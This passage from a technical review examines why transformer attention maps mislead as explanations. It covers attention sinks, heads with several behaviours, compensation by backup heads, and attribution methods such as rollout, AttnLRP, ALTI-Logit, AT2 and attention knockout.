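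Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the output of a head at position i as a sum over the positions j that it reads:

output = Σ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Position j contributes αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) to the head's output at position i, where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight, xⱼ is the vector at position j, and f(xⱼ) is what the head would add to the residual stream if position j had all the attention. The length of this contribution is the weight times the length of f(xⱼ), but an attention map shows only the weight.

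Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a position whose transformed vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a position whose transformed vector has length 5. Their contributions have lengths 0.09 and 0.5, so the position with nine tenths of the attention contributes less than a fifth as much as the other.

Something similar happens with BERT's separator token, which marks the end of each passage. Earlier researchers had found that many heads give this token very large weights, although changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the weights and the lengths of the vectors they multiply in all 144 heads, using 992 Wikipedia extracts. The separators contributed little because their vectors were short. Across separator positions, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the two tended to cancel out. The correlation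 was −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for ordinary words.

The correction is therefore large for special tokens and usually modest for ordinary words. In an average head, the standard deviation of the vector lengths was 22% of their mean, far less than in the invented example. Common words still had shorter vectors than rare ones (a rank correlation of 0.75 between length and frequency rank), while the weights had almost no relation to frequency (0.06). BERT thus reduces the contribution of common words through vector length, which attention maps do not show.

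Length is still an incomplete measure because it ignores direction. Two long contributions that point in opposite directions can cancel out, and different mixtures of vectors can have the same average. If three positions hold the values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both produce 2, although they fall on entirely different positions. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) proves that infinitely many sets of weights give the same output whenever the text has more tokens than the head dimension, which is the number of entries in a value vector. The head dimension is typically 64 or 128, and a page of text has more tokens than that.

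These alternative weights leave the output unchanged, whereas Jain and Wallace's substitutes only kept the prediction close. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection still applies, since the head's own queries and keys might never produce the alternative weights. But the proof shows that the output does not determine a unique heatmap.

The model then adds the head's output to a residual stream that already holds a lot of other information. In a later analysis of models like BERT, Goro Kobayashi and his co-authors also included the residual stream and the normalization step that rescales it. They found that attention between tokens affected the internal vectors less than researchers had assumed.

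### Attention sinks

BERT's separator token is an attention sink, a position that receives a very large share of attention, out of proportion to its meaning. In autoregressive models, the sink is usually the first token of the text, whatever that token is.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues found this effect while trying to reduce the memory that long conversations use (*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, 2023). A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and the researchers tried storing only those of the most recent tokens. They tested Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that the model is choosing between. Perplexity was 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, but 5.40 with the first four tokens of the book and the latest 1,020. It was 5.60 when they replaced those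 first four tokens with line breaks, so the model needed some tokens at the start of the text, but their content hardly mattered.

One explanation is that the attention weights in each row must sum to 1, so a head has to assign all of its attention even when no token is relevant. The causal mask lets every later position attend to the first token, so training easily turns that token into a place for unneeded attention.

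This also explains why removing a token with no useful content can do so much damage. Suppose the sink has a weight of 0.8 and a vector close to zero, and the other positions share the remaining 0.2. If the sink is removed, the softmax multiplies each of the other weights by five so that they sum to 1. Contributions that had been small become large throughout the network. The damage varies, though. For Falcon-7B, perplexity was 12.12 with the initial tokens in memory and 17.90 without them.

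Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, tested whether attention sinks depend on meaningful text. They counted a head as having a sink if its average weight on a position exceeded 0.3. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads had a sink at the first token on ordinary text, and 91% did on random strings of tokens. The first token's keys pointed in nearly the same direction as most queries, which gave it high scores regardless of the text, and its value vectors were much shorter than those of other tokens.

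They then trained small models in which each head had an extra key that belonged to no token and had a value fixed at zero. About 73% of heads used it as a sink, none used the first token, and the models predicted text as well as without it. When they gave the extra key a long value vector instead, the sink went back to the first token. Training therefore seems to favour sinks that contribute little, which is strong evidence that the large weights are not there to collect information.

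Replacing the softmax nearly removes the effect. With sigmoid attention, each position gets its own weight between 0 and 1, and the weights need not sum to 1. In a model with a billion parameters, switching to sigmoid attention cut the share of heads with a sink from 45% to about 2%, while the loss, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 3.07 to 3.10. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) supports this explanation with a proof about tasks in which a model must act when a trigger appears and do nothing otherwise. To solve such a task, a softmax model must have at least one layer in which some position without a trigger puts nearly all its attention on the start token. A model that uses the ReLU function instead of the softmax can solve these tasks without doing so.

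Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, examine how a model benefits from attention heads that do almost nothing. Every attention layer mixes information between positions, and too much mixing makes the vectors at different positions too similar to be useful. A head that gives most of its attention to a near-zero vector adds very little, so it slows this mixing down. The researchers changed "greatest" to "best" in a passage about Shakespeare and followed the effect through the layers of Gemma 7B. The change spread much further to other positions when the special token that marks the start of the text was missing.

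One head in Gemma's first layer is a small example of this. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, it attends to the start token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token has the shortest, so the head makes a large change when it attends to the apostrophe and almost none when it attends to the start token.

Barbero and colleagues expected stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, because both have more mixing to limit. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with an average weight of at least 0.8 on the first token was 46% for the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% for the one with 70 billion and 78% for the one with 405 billion. Small models that they trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many. They also trained models with and without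 a start token that always came first:

| Start token always first in training | Start token present in the test | Heads with a sink at the first position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 65.10% | 2.69 |
| No | No | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| Yes | Yes | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Yes | No | 0.05% | 7.56 |

In the last row, the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by a factor of about 130 on average. This shows that the model depends heavily on its sink, but it does not show that mixing causes the drop, because a text without a start token is also unlike anything the model saw in training. The sigmoid models do almost as well with practically no sinks, so sinks seem to be useful to a model with a softmax rather than necessary for modelling language.

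A token can be essential even when many of the heads that attend to it can be removed, as *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for heads they could switch off for a given input. Across 14 models, they could switch off more than 12% of heads on average and keep accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, within one percentage point of the original. The length of a head's output was the best guide to whether it was inactive. When they looked only for large weights on the first token, they missed more than 7% of the inactive heads on average, because a head can also spread its attention over several short vectors.

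Whether a head is inactive also depends on the text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in Llama 2 7B that attends to various tokens in code from GitHub but mostly to a sink in Wikipedia articles. A label such as "sink head" may therefore apply only to some kinds of text.

Some sinks do affect the model's representations, however. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied image transformers and found two kinds of sink that a heatmap alone cannot distinguish, because both appear as a bright vertical stripe. The first kind had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, and setting those vectors to zero made little difference to the model's final representations. The second kind had vectors of ordinary length and passed the same contribution to many positions at once, and removing that contribution changed the representations.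 How common the second kind is in language models remains unknown, since these interventions were on image models. Diffusion language models also have sinks, but Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *One Token Is Enough* that these move between denoising steps.

### What a position holds by the middle layers

Even a value vector with a large norm may hold little information about the word at its position, because each layer mixes in information from other positions. *On Identifiability in Transformers* found heavy mixing, although the original token can usually still be identified from the vector. This becomes harder in later layers.

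*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case. The paper presents a tool from the AI company Anthropic for inspecting attention heads. The tool collects examples of what a head attends to across a large body of text, so that researchers need not judge the head by one sentence. Luger, Kamath and colleagues used it on Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's language models.

In one text, an attention head in the middle layers attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87. The word "a" itself doesn't explain this weight. Luger and colleagues used QK attribution, which divides an attention score among pairs of features. Features are recognizable pieces of information in the model's internal vectors. The pair that contributed most was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a".

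The text was about a trip to Zambia and had already mentioned "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. An earlier head attended from "a" to that name and wrote features related to Zambia to the position of "a". The later head then matched "Ivory" against those features.

The researchers tested this by changing the country in the text. When they replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. It was 0.10 with Lusaka, the Zambian capital, and the median across the other 51 African countries was 0.27. The head therefore responds to a country that differs from the one the text is about, but a mismatch doesn't fully explain the weight on "a", because the median is well below 0.87. These replacements changed the query, not the earlier part of the text. To confirm the role of the earlier head, one would disable it and check whether the weight on "a" falls.

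The heatmap labels the column "a", but the relevant word was "chikumbuso". The information arrived in two steps, and the later head's map shows only one of them.

### Heads with several behaviours

People often name a head after the task on which someone first noticed it, and then interpret every large weight as part of that task. Luger and colleagues re-examined an early-layer head in Haiku 3.5 that earlier research had identified as helping to measure the width of a line of text. At a line break, this head attends to the previous line break.

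The head had two other behaviours. The model's tokenizer splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". It also attends from the end of a long word to its beginning, for example from "ability" to "interpret". To check that these behaviours were distinct, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The head's queries, keys and outputs each fell into three clusters.

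Researchers can find a behaviour and still describe it inaccurately. The examples and the QK attributions suggested that the head handled all years from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried each year in turn in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Someone who had looked at a dozen heatmaps would probably have missed this limit.

It seems normal for an attention head to have several behaviours. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined GPT-2 small with sparse autoencoders, networks that break internal vectors down into features, and estimated that about 90% of the heads perform at least two different tasks. The estimate depends on people judging whether each head's ten main features are related, so the exact figure is uncertain. The study confirmed the result for one head without autoencoders, by showing that disabling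 it did more damage than disabling any other head in its layer on each of two unrelated tasks.

A head that seems to perform a narrow task is sometimes performing a broader one. Another head in Haiku 3.5 had seemed to select the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues found that it also matched other kinds of relevant content, such as the sentiment requested in a classification task, and copied that content to the output. Their best guess is that in all these cases the head identifies what the text is about to mention again. They are not fully convinced, partly because they have no description precise enough to test.

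In a poem, a third head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The QK attributions involve the vowel sounds, and the head used the rhyme to find the place in an earlier line that corresponded to the current one. It then copied the line break that had come next there, promoting a line break after "gleam". The attention map alone could be misread as showing the model choosing a rhyme.

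The head from the Ivory Coast example is more puzzling. Its most active examples mostly involve places, people and teams, but in sentences that Luger and colleagues wrote themselves, it connected things that don't belong together. It attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić had played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to Zambia, the one non-European country in a list.

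They then generated 185 sentences, each saying that five cities were in a certain country when one of them was not. In 98% of these sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. Before the head acts, the vector for a country is somewhat similar to those of its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). After the head turns these vectors into queries and keys, the average is −0.47, while for foreign cities it is close to zero. Cities in the right country therefore get lower scores, which leaves most of the attention for the foreign city.

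The researchers call this same-set suppression. It is well supported for sentences of this type, but they could not find it cleanly in ordinary text. Some of the head's strongest examples do not involve places at all, and others involve places from a single region with no odd one out. They conclude that same-set suppression is only part of what the head does. Even so, it shows that heatmaps can mislead, because a large weight here marks a city that does not belong to the country.

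### Compensation by other heads

The problems described so far can make a weight look more important than it is. Compensation can instead hide a head's importance when researchers disable it.

The best-known case concerns sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes them. Several "name mover" heads output the name that has appeared only once. Other heads, called "backup name mover" heads, normally do not, but start doing so when the name movers are disabled.

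Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In the intact model, the score for the right name exceeds the score for the wrong one by 2.57. Disabling the three main name movers changes this margin by only 0.28. That small change understates how much the three heads matter, because disabling them together with eight backups does 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the sum of the separate effects.

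To find backups, the researchers measured the effect of disabling each head in the intact model and again after removing the name movers, then looked for the heads whose effect increased most. They also removed the name movers while holding the backups' outputs at their original values, so that the backups could not compensate. The margin fell sharply, which is good evidence that the backups had been sustaining the behaviour.

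Compensation also occurs outside this sentence type. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disable one attention layer, another makes up for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual heads on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next token with the fall in that score after they replaced the head's output with one from an unrelated text. If a head contributes 0.5 directly but the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3.

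Researchers have found that several families of models compensate for the removal of a head, but the compensation was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. In some cases the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the effect came from normalization. Removing a head often shortens the vector in the residual stream, and normalization then scales up everything that remains, even if no other head changes its behaviour.

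In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute that backups switch on at all. They argue that some components already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that removing the signal also removes this opposition. Suppose one component adds 3 to the score of the right answer, a counterweight subtracts 1, and everything else adds 3, for a total of 5. If the counterweight responds in proportion to the first component, disabling that component brings both contributions to zero and leaves a total of 3. The score falls by 2 instead of 3, so a backup appears to have added 1.

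To test this, they varied the strength of a signal gradually instead of removing it, in four models that judged whether statements were true. They write the contribution of a later component as

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the signal (1 in the intact model, 0 when it is absent, −1 when it is reversed), "own" is what the component contributes without it, and γ is fixed. A negative γ makes the component a counterweight. In the example above, "own" is 0 and γ is −1. A backup that switched on only after a loss would instead stay flat and then rise.

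Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to the contributions at three signal strengths also predicted those at strengths in between, typically to within 9% of each component's range. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these models, although another smooth curve might fit as well. The proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components that promote or suppress words for "true" and "false". In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

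On either account, a small change after disabling a head is weak evidence that its attention did not matter. A small change after setting a single large weight to zero in an early or middle layer is also weak evidence, because later layers can still compensate. This is less of a concern for Serrano and Smith's erasure tests, which changed only the last attention layer.

### What stands in the way of interpreting attention

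Some attention heads have several behaviours, so it is natural to look for better units of analysis. For feed-forward networks, researchers can already train a substitute network whose parts each respond to one recognizable thing, though it matches the original imperfectly. Luger and colleagues want to do the same for attention and describe four obstacles.

Researchers do not know what the right units of analysis look like, so they study heads as a stand-in, and they have done less work on heads that act over long distances. They also tend to examine one weight at a time, which would miss a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B".

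A head is also hard to interpret when it combines unrelated behaviours, as the line-width head does. The converse problem is superposition, in which several heads share one behaviour and none makes sense alone. Luger and colleagues suspect that this happens but have no confirmed example from a real language model.

Even if researchers found the right units, those units could still be hard to describe. A neuron in a feed-forward network writes in a single direction, so a short label may describe it well, but an attention head compares queries and keys with dozens of dimensions and can write in many directions. The answer-selection head may do one thing and still be hard to describe simply, because it responds to relevant content in so many forms.

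The researchers are still optimistic, mainly because they easily found examples of most of these obstacles once they had the tool. New methods can be tested on these examples. For example, a successful method should replace the line-width head with three simpler heads, one for each behaviour, that together reproduce its output. Other researchers can look for similar cases, since Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced a public version of the tool that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

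## Methods that correct or explain attention weights

An attention map covers one head in one layer, and it does not show what the head copies or why it attends where it does. Researchers have tried to supply the missing information by combining the maps of all layers, tracing an output score back to the input tokens, running experiments to learn which heads and connections matter, or breaking down the score behind a single attention weight.

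### Attention rollout

By the upper layers, each position holds a mixture of many tokens, so a weight on a position there is not a weight on one word. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to estimate how much of each input token the mixture contains. The method needs only the attention maps. In each layer, it averages the maps of all heads into one matrix A, then averages A with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

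Â = ½A + ½I

The identity matrix represents the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector forward. Rollout then multiplies the matrices of all the layers. This adds up every possible route from a token to a position, and each route contributes the product of the weights along it.

A two-token example with invented numbers shows how this can change the picture. The model has two layers and a causal mask, so the first token attends only to itself and its row is always (1, 0). The second token's row is (0.8, 0.2) in layer 1 and (0.4, 0.6) in layer 2. Averaging with the identity matrix turns these rows into (0.4, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.8). Rollout for the second token is then:

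0.2 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0.4, 0.6) = (0.52, 0.48)

The last layer's attention map gives the second position more weight than the first, 0.6 to 0.4, but rollout gives the first token slightly more weight than the second. This is because two fifths of what the second position contained when layer 2 attended to it had already come from the first token.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each token to a position. In the example, both tokens get 0.6, because a route's capacity is its smallest weight rather than the product of its weights. Attention flow therefore tends to identify a group of important tokens without clearly ranking them, and it takes much longer to compute.

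Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer transformer without a causal mask, which they trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, which fits the diagnosis, since information from different positions has not yet been mixed there.

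Rollout's gain over raw attention was much smaller in a pretrained model. When Abnar and Zuidema compared the methods against gradients, rollout scored 0.54 in the small model but only 0.13 in a version of BERT trained to classify sentiment, where raw attention scored 0.09.

Rollout also works badly with a causal mask, as Abnar and Zuidema warned. The first position can only hold the first token, and later positions keep taking in earlier tokens, so the first token's share tends to grow over many layers. If the example had ten layers like layer 1, the second token's share of its own position would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. Attention sinks at the first token make this worse. *AtMan* (2023) reports that on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1 in a model that generates text. The paper's own method, which suppresses attention to one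 token at a time, reached 73.7.

Rollout has other faults that no normalization would fix. It ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, and it assumes that the residual stream and the attention heads always contribute equally. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how information could spread through the attention weights, not how the model's internal vectors actually change.

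### Weighting the maps by their effect on an output

Rollout gives the same heatmap for every output, so a film review's map for "positive" would be identical to its map for "negative". Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, addressed this by choosing an output first. For each attention weight, they compute the gradient of that output's score with respect to the weight, and a relevance value that estimates how much of the score passed through the weight. They multiply the two, set negative products to zero, average over heads, add the identity matrix and multiply the resulting matrices across layers, as in rollout.

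A later version drops the relevance value and multiplies the gradient by the attention weight. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to "dull" and 0.3 to "gorgeous". If the gradient of the "positive" score is −2 for the weight on "dull" and 1 for the weight on "gorgeous", the products are −1.2 and 0.3. The method keeps only positive products, so the map for "positive" shows only "gorgeous", although "dull" has twice the weight. If the gradients for "negative" have the opposite signs, the map for "negative" shows only "dull".

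Chefer and colleagues tested their original method mainly on an image transformer. They masked each image's pixels from most to least relevant and measured the model's average accuracy as they did so, where lower accuracy means a better ranking. Average accuracy was 17.0% for their method, 20.1% for rollout and 24.0% for raw attention. It was 18.0% when their method used only the attention layer nearest the output, so most of the improvement came from the gradients and relevance values and little from combining layers. Their test on text compared the highlights with words that people had marked as reasons, so it measured plausibility more than faithfulness.

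Because the method sets negative products to zero, the map for "positive" does not show that "dull" counted against the verdict. A user therefore cannot tell from the map how close the decision was.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score of the chosen output rather than from the attention map. It divides that score among the components of the layer below, then repeats this down to the input tokens. If a unit has a relevance of 5 and its value of 10 is the sum of 6 from one input and 4 from another, the inputs receive relevances of 3 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Individual relevances can be negative, so the method can show evidence against an output.

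Attention multiplies a weight by a value, and both depend on the text, so it is unclear how to divide the credit for the result. For example, a weight of 0.25 and a value of 8 contribute 2 to a head's output. In an earlier version called CP-LRP, Ali and colleagues treated the weight as a constant and gave all the credit to the value. This credits the position that the head copied from, but nothing that led the head to attend there. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) gives half to each and passes the weight's half back through the softmax to the query and key, so tokens that influenced where the head attended also receive credit. In the terms of Elhage and colleagues, CP-LRP follows only the OV circuit, while AttnLRP also follows the QK circuit.

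Achtibat and colleagues compared these methods by removing tokens in order of relevance. The first two columns of the table show how much more the output score falls when the most relevant tokens are removed first than when the least relevant are. The last column shows how often the token rated most relevant was inside the correct answer to a SQuAD question.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, film reviews | Llama 2 7B, next word in Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, SQuAD |
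|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 | 3% |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 5% |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% |
| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 | 86% |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% |

Rollout did worse than random scores in both tests on Llama 2, even though Achtibat and colleagues had tuned its settings. It also found the answer only 2% of the time in Flan-T5, whose encoder has no causal mask, so the mask is probably not the only reason rollout fails. Weighting the attention maps by gradients improves the results greatly, which suggests that the attention weights held useful information that rollout had discarded. AttnLRP does best in every column and needs about as much computation as one backward pass.

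AttnLRP's scores still depend on arbitrary choices, such as the order in which a network multiplies the same numbers. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network first multiplies 2 by 3, splitting the result equally at each step gives 12 to the 4 and 6 to each of the others. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6. The paper also reports a correlation of only 0.79 between the AttnLRP scores of two image classifiers that computed identical outputs in a different order. These classifiers had no softmax, which prevents this kind of reordering in a real transformer, so the result shows a weakness in the rule but not how much it affects language models.

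You and colleagues also compared the methods with leave-one-out in BERT. On single sentences from film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.08 for rollout. They attribute AttnLRP's lower correlation to the step through the softmax, because skipping that step in the middle and later layers improved agreement with leave-one-out the most. On full reviews, however, the two LRP methods were almost level, at 0.26 and 0.25.

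Leave-one-out is a questionable standard here. You and colleagues removed tokens from the full reviews in order of relevance, either most relevant first or least relevant first. The gap between the two orders was 3.14 when leave-one-out ranked the tokens, compared with 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP. Redundancy is a likely reason, as it was in Serrano and Smith's erasure tests. A method that disagrees with leave-one-out may therefore better predict the effect of removing many words.

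*Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier LRP methods for transformers also ignored the encoding of token positions, so they lost some of the relevance and their scores didn't add up to the output.

### Dividing an output score among the input tokens

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALTI-Logit, which uses the residual stream more directly. A model's logit for a word is the raw score that the softmax converts into a probability. The model computes the logit from the final vector in the residual stream. That vector is a running sum, so the logit is also a sum, with a separate term for each position that each attention layer read.

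Those terms belong to positions, so the method next estimates each input token's share of each position. It multiplies matrices across layers, as rollout does, but calculates the shares from the transformed vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues studied, not from the raw weights. In an example from the paper, two positions contribute 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The token "upon" makes up half of the first position and a quarter of the second, so it contributes 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

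ALTI-Logit can also explain why a model scored one word above another. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 small gave "has" a logit 3.1 higher than "have". ALTI-Logit traced this difference to "report", the word that makes the verb singular. Word deletion and two gradient methods highlighted other words, and their results differed from one another. Across several models and grammatical rules, ALTI-Logit was better than these methods at identifying the words that determine the correct form, especially when those words were far from the prediction. In GPT-2 XL, errors were also more common when those words contributed little, which is some evidence that the scores reflect what the model used.

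ALTI-Logit reports how much the feed-forward networks contribute to the logit but doesn't trace those contributions back to tokens, so part of the logit remains unexplained. It also treats the attention weights as constants, so, like CP-LRP, it misses the effect a token has by changing where a head attends.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the version of LRP that treats attention weights as constant, using about 29,000 examples of subject-verb agreement from real text. The table shows how often the subject was among the two tokens with the highest scores.

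| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 86.7% | 88.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| LRP | 73.8% | 82.3% | 69.0% | 74.7% |
| AttnLRP | 70.5% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| Gradient | 59.2% | 57.9% | 28.3% | 27.5% |
| Random scores | 27.7% | 27.7% | 24.1% | 24.1% |

ALTI-Logit does best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP on Llama, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. In Llama, ALTI-Logit also gave a high score to the start token, the usual attention sink. The test assumes that a model which chooses the right verb did so because of the subject. That assumption is reasonable for grammar but much harder to make for other tasks, such as answering a medical question.

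A heatmap can also show contributions instead of weights. The *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) displays a contribution map beside each head's attention map. Each row of the contribution map sums to the head's importance at that step, whereas each row of attention weights sums to 1. A head that puts all its attention on a sink would have a bright attention map and an almost blank contribution map.

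### Learning which heads are informative

Averaging over heads assumes that they are all equally informative. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learned from experiments how far to rely on each head. Their method, AT2, gives a piece of text s the score

score(s) = Σ θₕ aₕ(s)

where aₕ(s) is the attention that head h gives to s while the model writes its answer, and θₕ is a fixed coefficient for that head.

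Suppose one head gives 0.1 of its attention to the first sentence of a document and 0.5 to the second, while another gives 0.8 and 0.1. Averaging the heads gives the first sentence a score of 0.45 and the second 0.30. If experiments show that the first head is a much better guide, and the heads are given coefficients of 1 and 0.1, the first sentence scores 0.18 and the second 0.51.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found the coefficients using 2,000 training examples, removing a random half of the text 32 times for each. They recorded how the probability of the model's answer changed, then adjusted the coefficients so that the scores predicted these changes. This takes about 64,000 forward passes, but only once for each model. Scoring a new answer then requires no removals.

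AT2 was evaluated on Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using 400 examples from each of four datasets of news summaries and questions. It was also applied to a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, to see which parts of the model's written reasoning influenced its final answer. One test removed the five pieces of text with the highest scores and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. The other removed random sets of pieces and checked whether the sum of their scores predicted the size of the effect.

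AT2 beat average attention and gradients throughout. It roughly matched a method that runs at least 32 new removals for every answer it explains, although AT2 takes less than half the time of one forward pass. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned for the specific task. AT2's advantage over average attention was clearest in Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. For a question about the length of a field goal, one of that model's heads attended to the three distances named in the answer, while two others attended to unrelated text.

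Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to improve a model's answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine two passages hidden among several irrelevant ones. They kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and asked the model again. On 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than selecting passages by average attention or by 32 removals.

These results partly support the use of attention weights as explanations. A simple weighted sum of the weights can predict what happens when text is removed, so they do carry information about influence. Average attention performs poorly because of the averaging as well as the weights. The averaging may also help explain why average attention performed so unevenly across models in Basu and Chakraborty's tests.

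AT2 only partly vindicates attention weights, because it predicts the effect of removing text without showing how that effect comes about. A head may get a large coefficient because it attends to the same text as the heads that do the copying, and changing its weights might then not change the answer. The evidence of influence comes from removing text, and without it nobody would know which heads to rely on.

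Cohen-Wang and colleagues name two further limits. A sum of separate scores cannot capture interactions, such as two sentences that matter only together. Attention weights also reflect evidence for all the words a model is considering, such as both "cat" and "dog" if it gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) notes that both tests measure the probability of the original response and do not directly check whether the model still gets the task right.

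Attention-based scores have also done well in long conversations between users and AI agents. *Tokengeist* (2026) compared them with ContextCite, which fits a new model for each conversation to predict the effects of removing parts of it. On one set of conversations, the attention-based methods found the original source of a piece of information 89.5% to 94.1% of the time, compared with 83.2% to 84.5% for ContextCite. They needed one forward pass instead of ContextCite's 64. But ContextCite is designed to predict what removing information would do, which is not quite the same as finding where it came from.

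### Attention knockout

Researchers can test a connection directly by blocking it and measuring the output, a method called attention knockout. They set the chosen score to minus infinity before the softmax, as the causal mask does for later positions. In the earlier example of "The cat sat down", the row for "sat" was (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). Blocking "The" changes it to (0, 0.73, 0.27). If the prediction then changes, something about that connection mattered.

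AT2 learns from a broad intervention, in which Cohen-Wang and colleagues "removed" text by blocking attention to it in every layer and head. A narrower intervention blocks only the connection from the last position to one name, and only in certain layers. If blocking it in the early layers changes nothing but blocking it in later layers stops the model from using the name, information about the name probably travels along that connection in the later layers.

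AtMan's results can vary greatly with the task. In the table of removal tests above, it found the answer to most SQuAD questions but did slightly worse than random on film reviews. The answer to a SQuAD question is usually in one place, whereas the evidence in a review is often redundant. AtMan also needs a separate forward pass for every token, which takes a lot of compute for long texts.

A knockout can easily make a connection seem more or less important than it is. Blocking a sink can damage the output even when the sink held nothing useful, because all the other weights in the row increase. Blocking a connection that carries useful information may have no effect, because the information has another route. In Luger and colleagues' Ivory Coast example, blocking the direct connection from "Ivory" to "chikumbuso" would leave the route through "a" open, and later heads could also compensate.

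### QK attribution and head loadings

A knockout can show that a connection matters, but not why the head formed it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) developed QK attribution to explain this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Luger and colleagues later built the method into HeadVis.

Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to write the vectors at the query and key positions as sums of features. An attention score before the softmax comes from multiplying these two vectors, so it splits exactly into one term for each pair of features, plus terms for biases and for what the autoencoders missed. Suppose the query position has an "aunt" feature of strength 2, and the key position has a "name of an aunt" feature of strength 3 and a "start of sentence" feature of strength 1. If the head multiplies the first pair by 0.5 and the second by −0.4, the terms are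 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 and 2 × 1 × (−0.4) = −0.8. These add up to 2.2, and the match between "aunt" and "name of an aunt" explains why the score is high.

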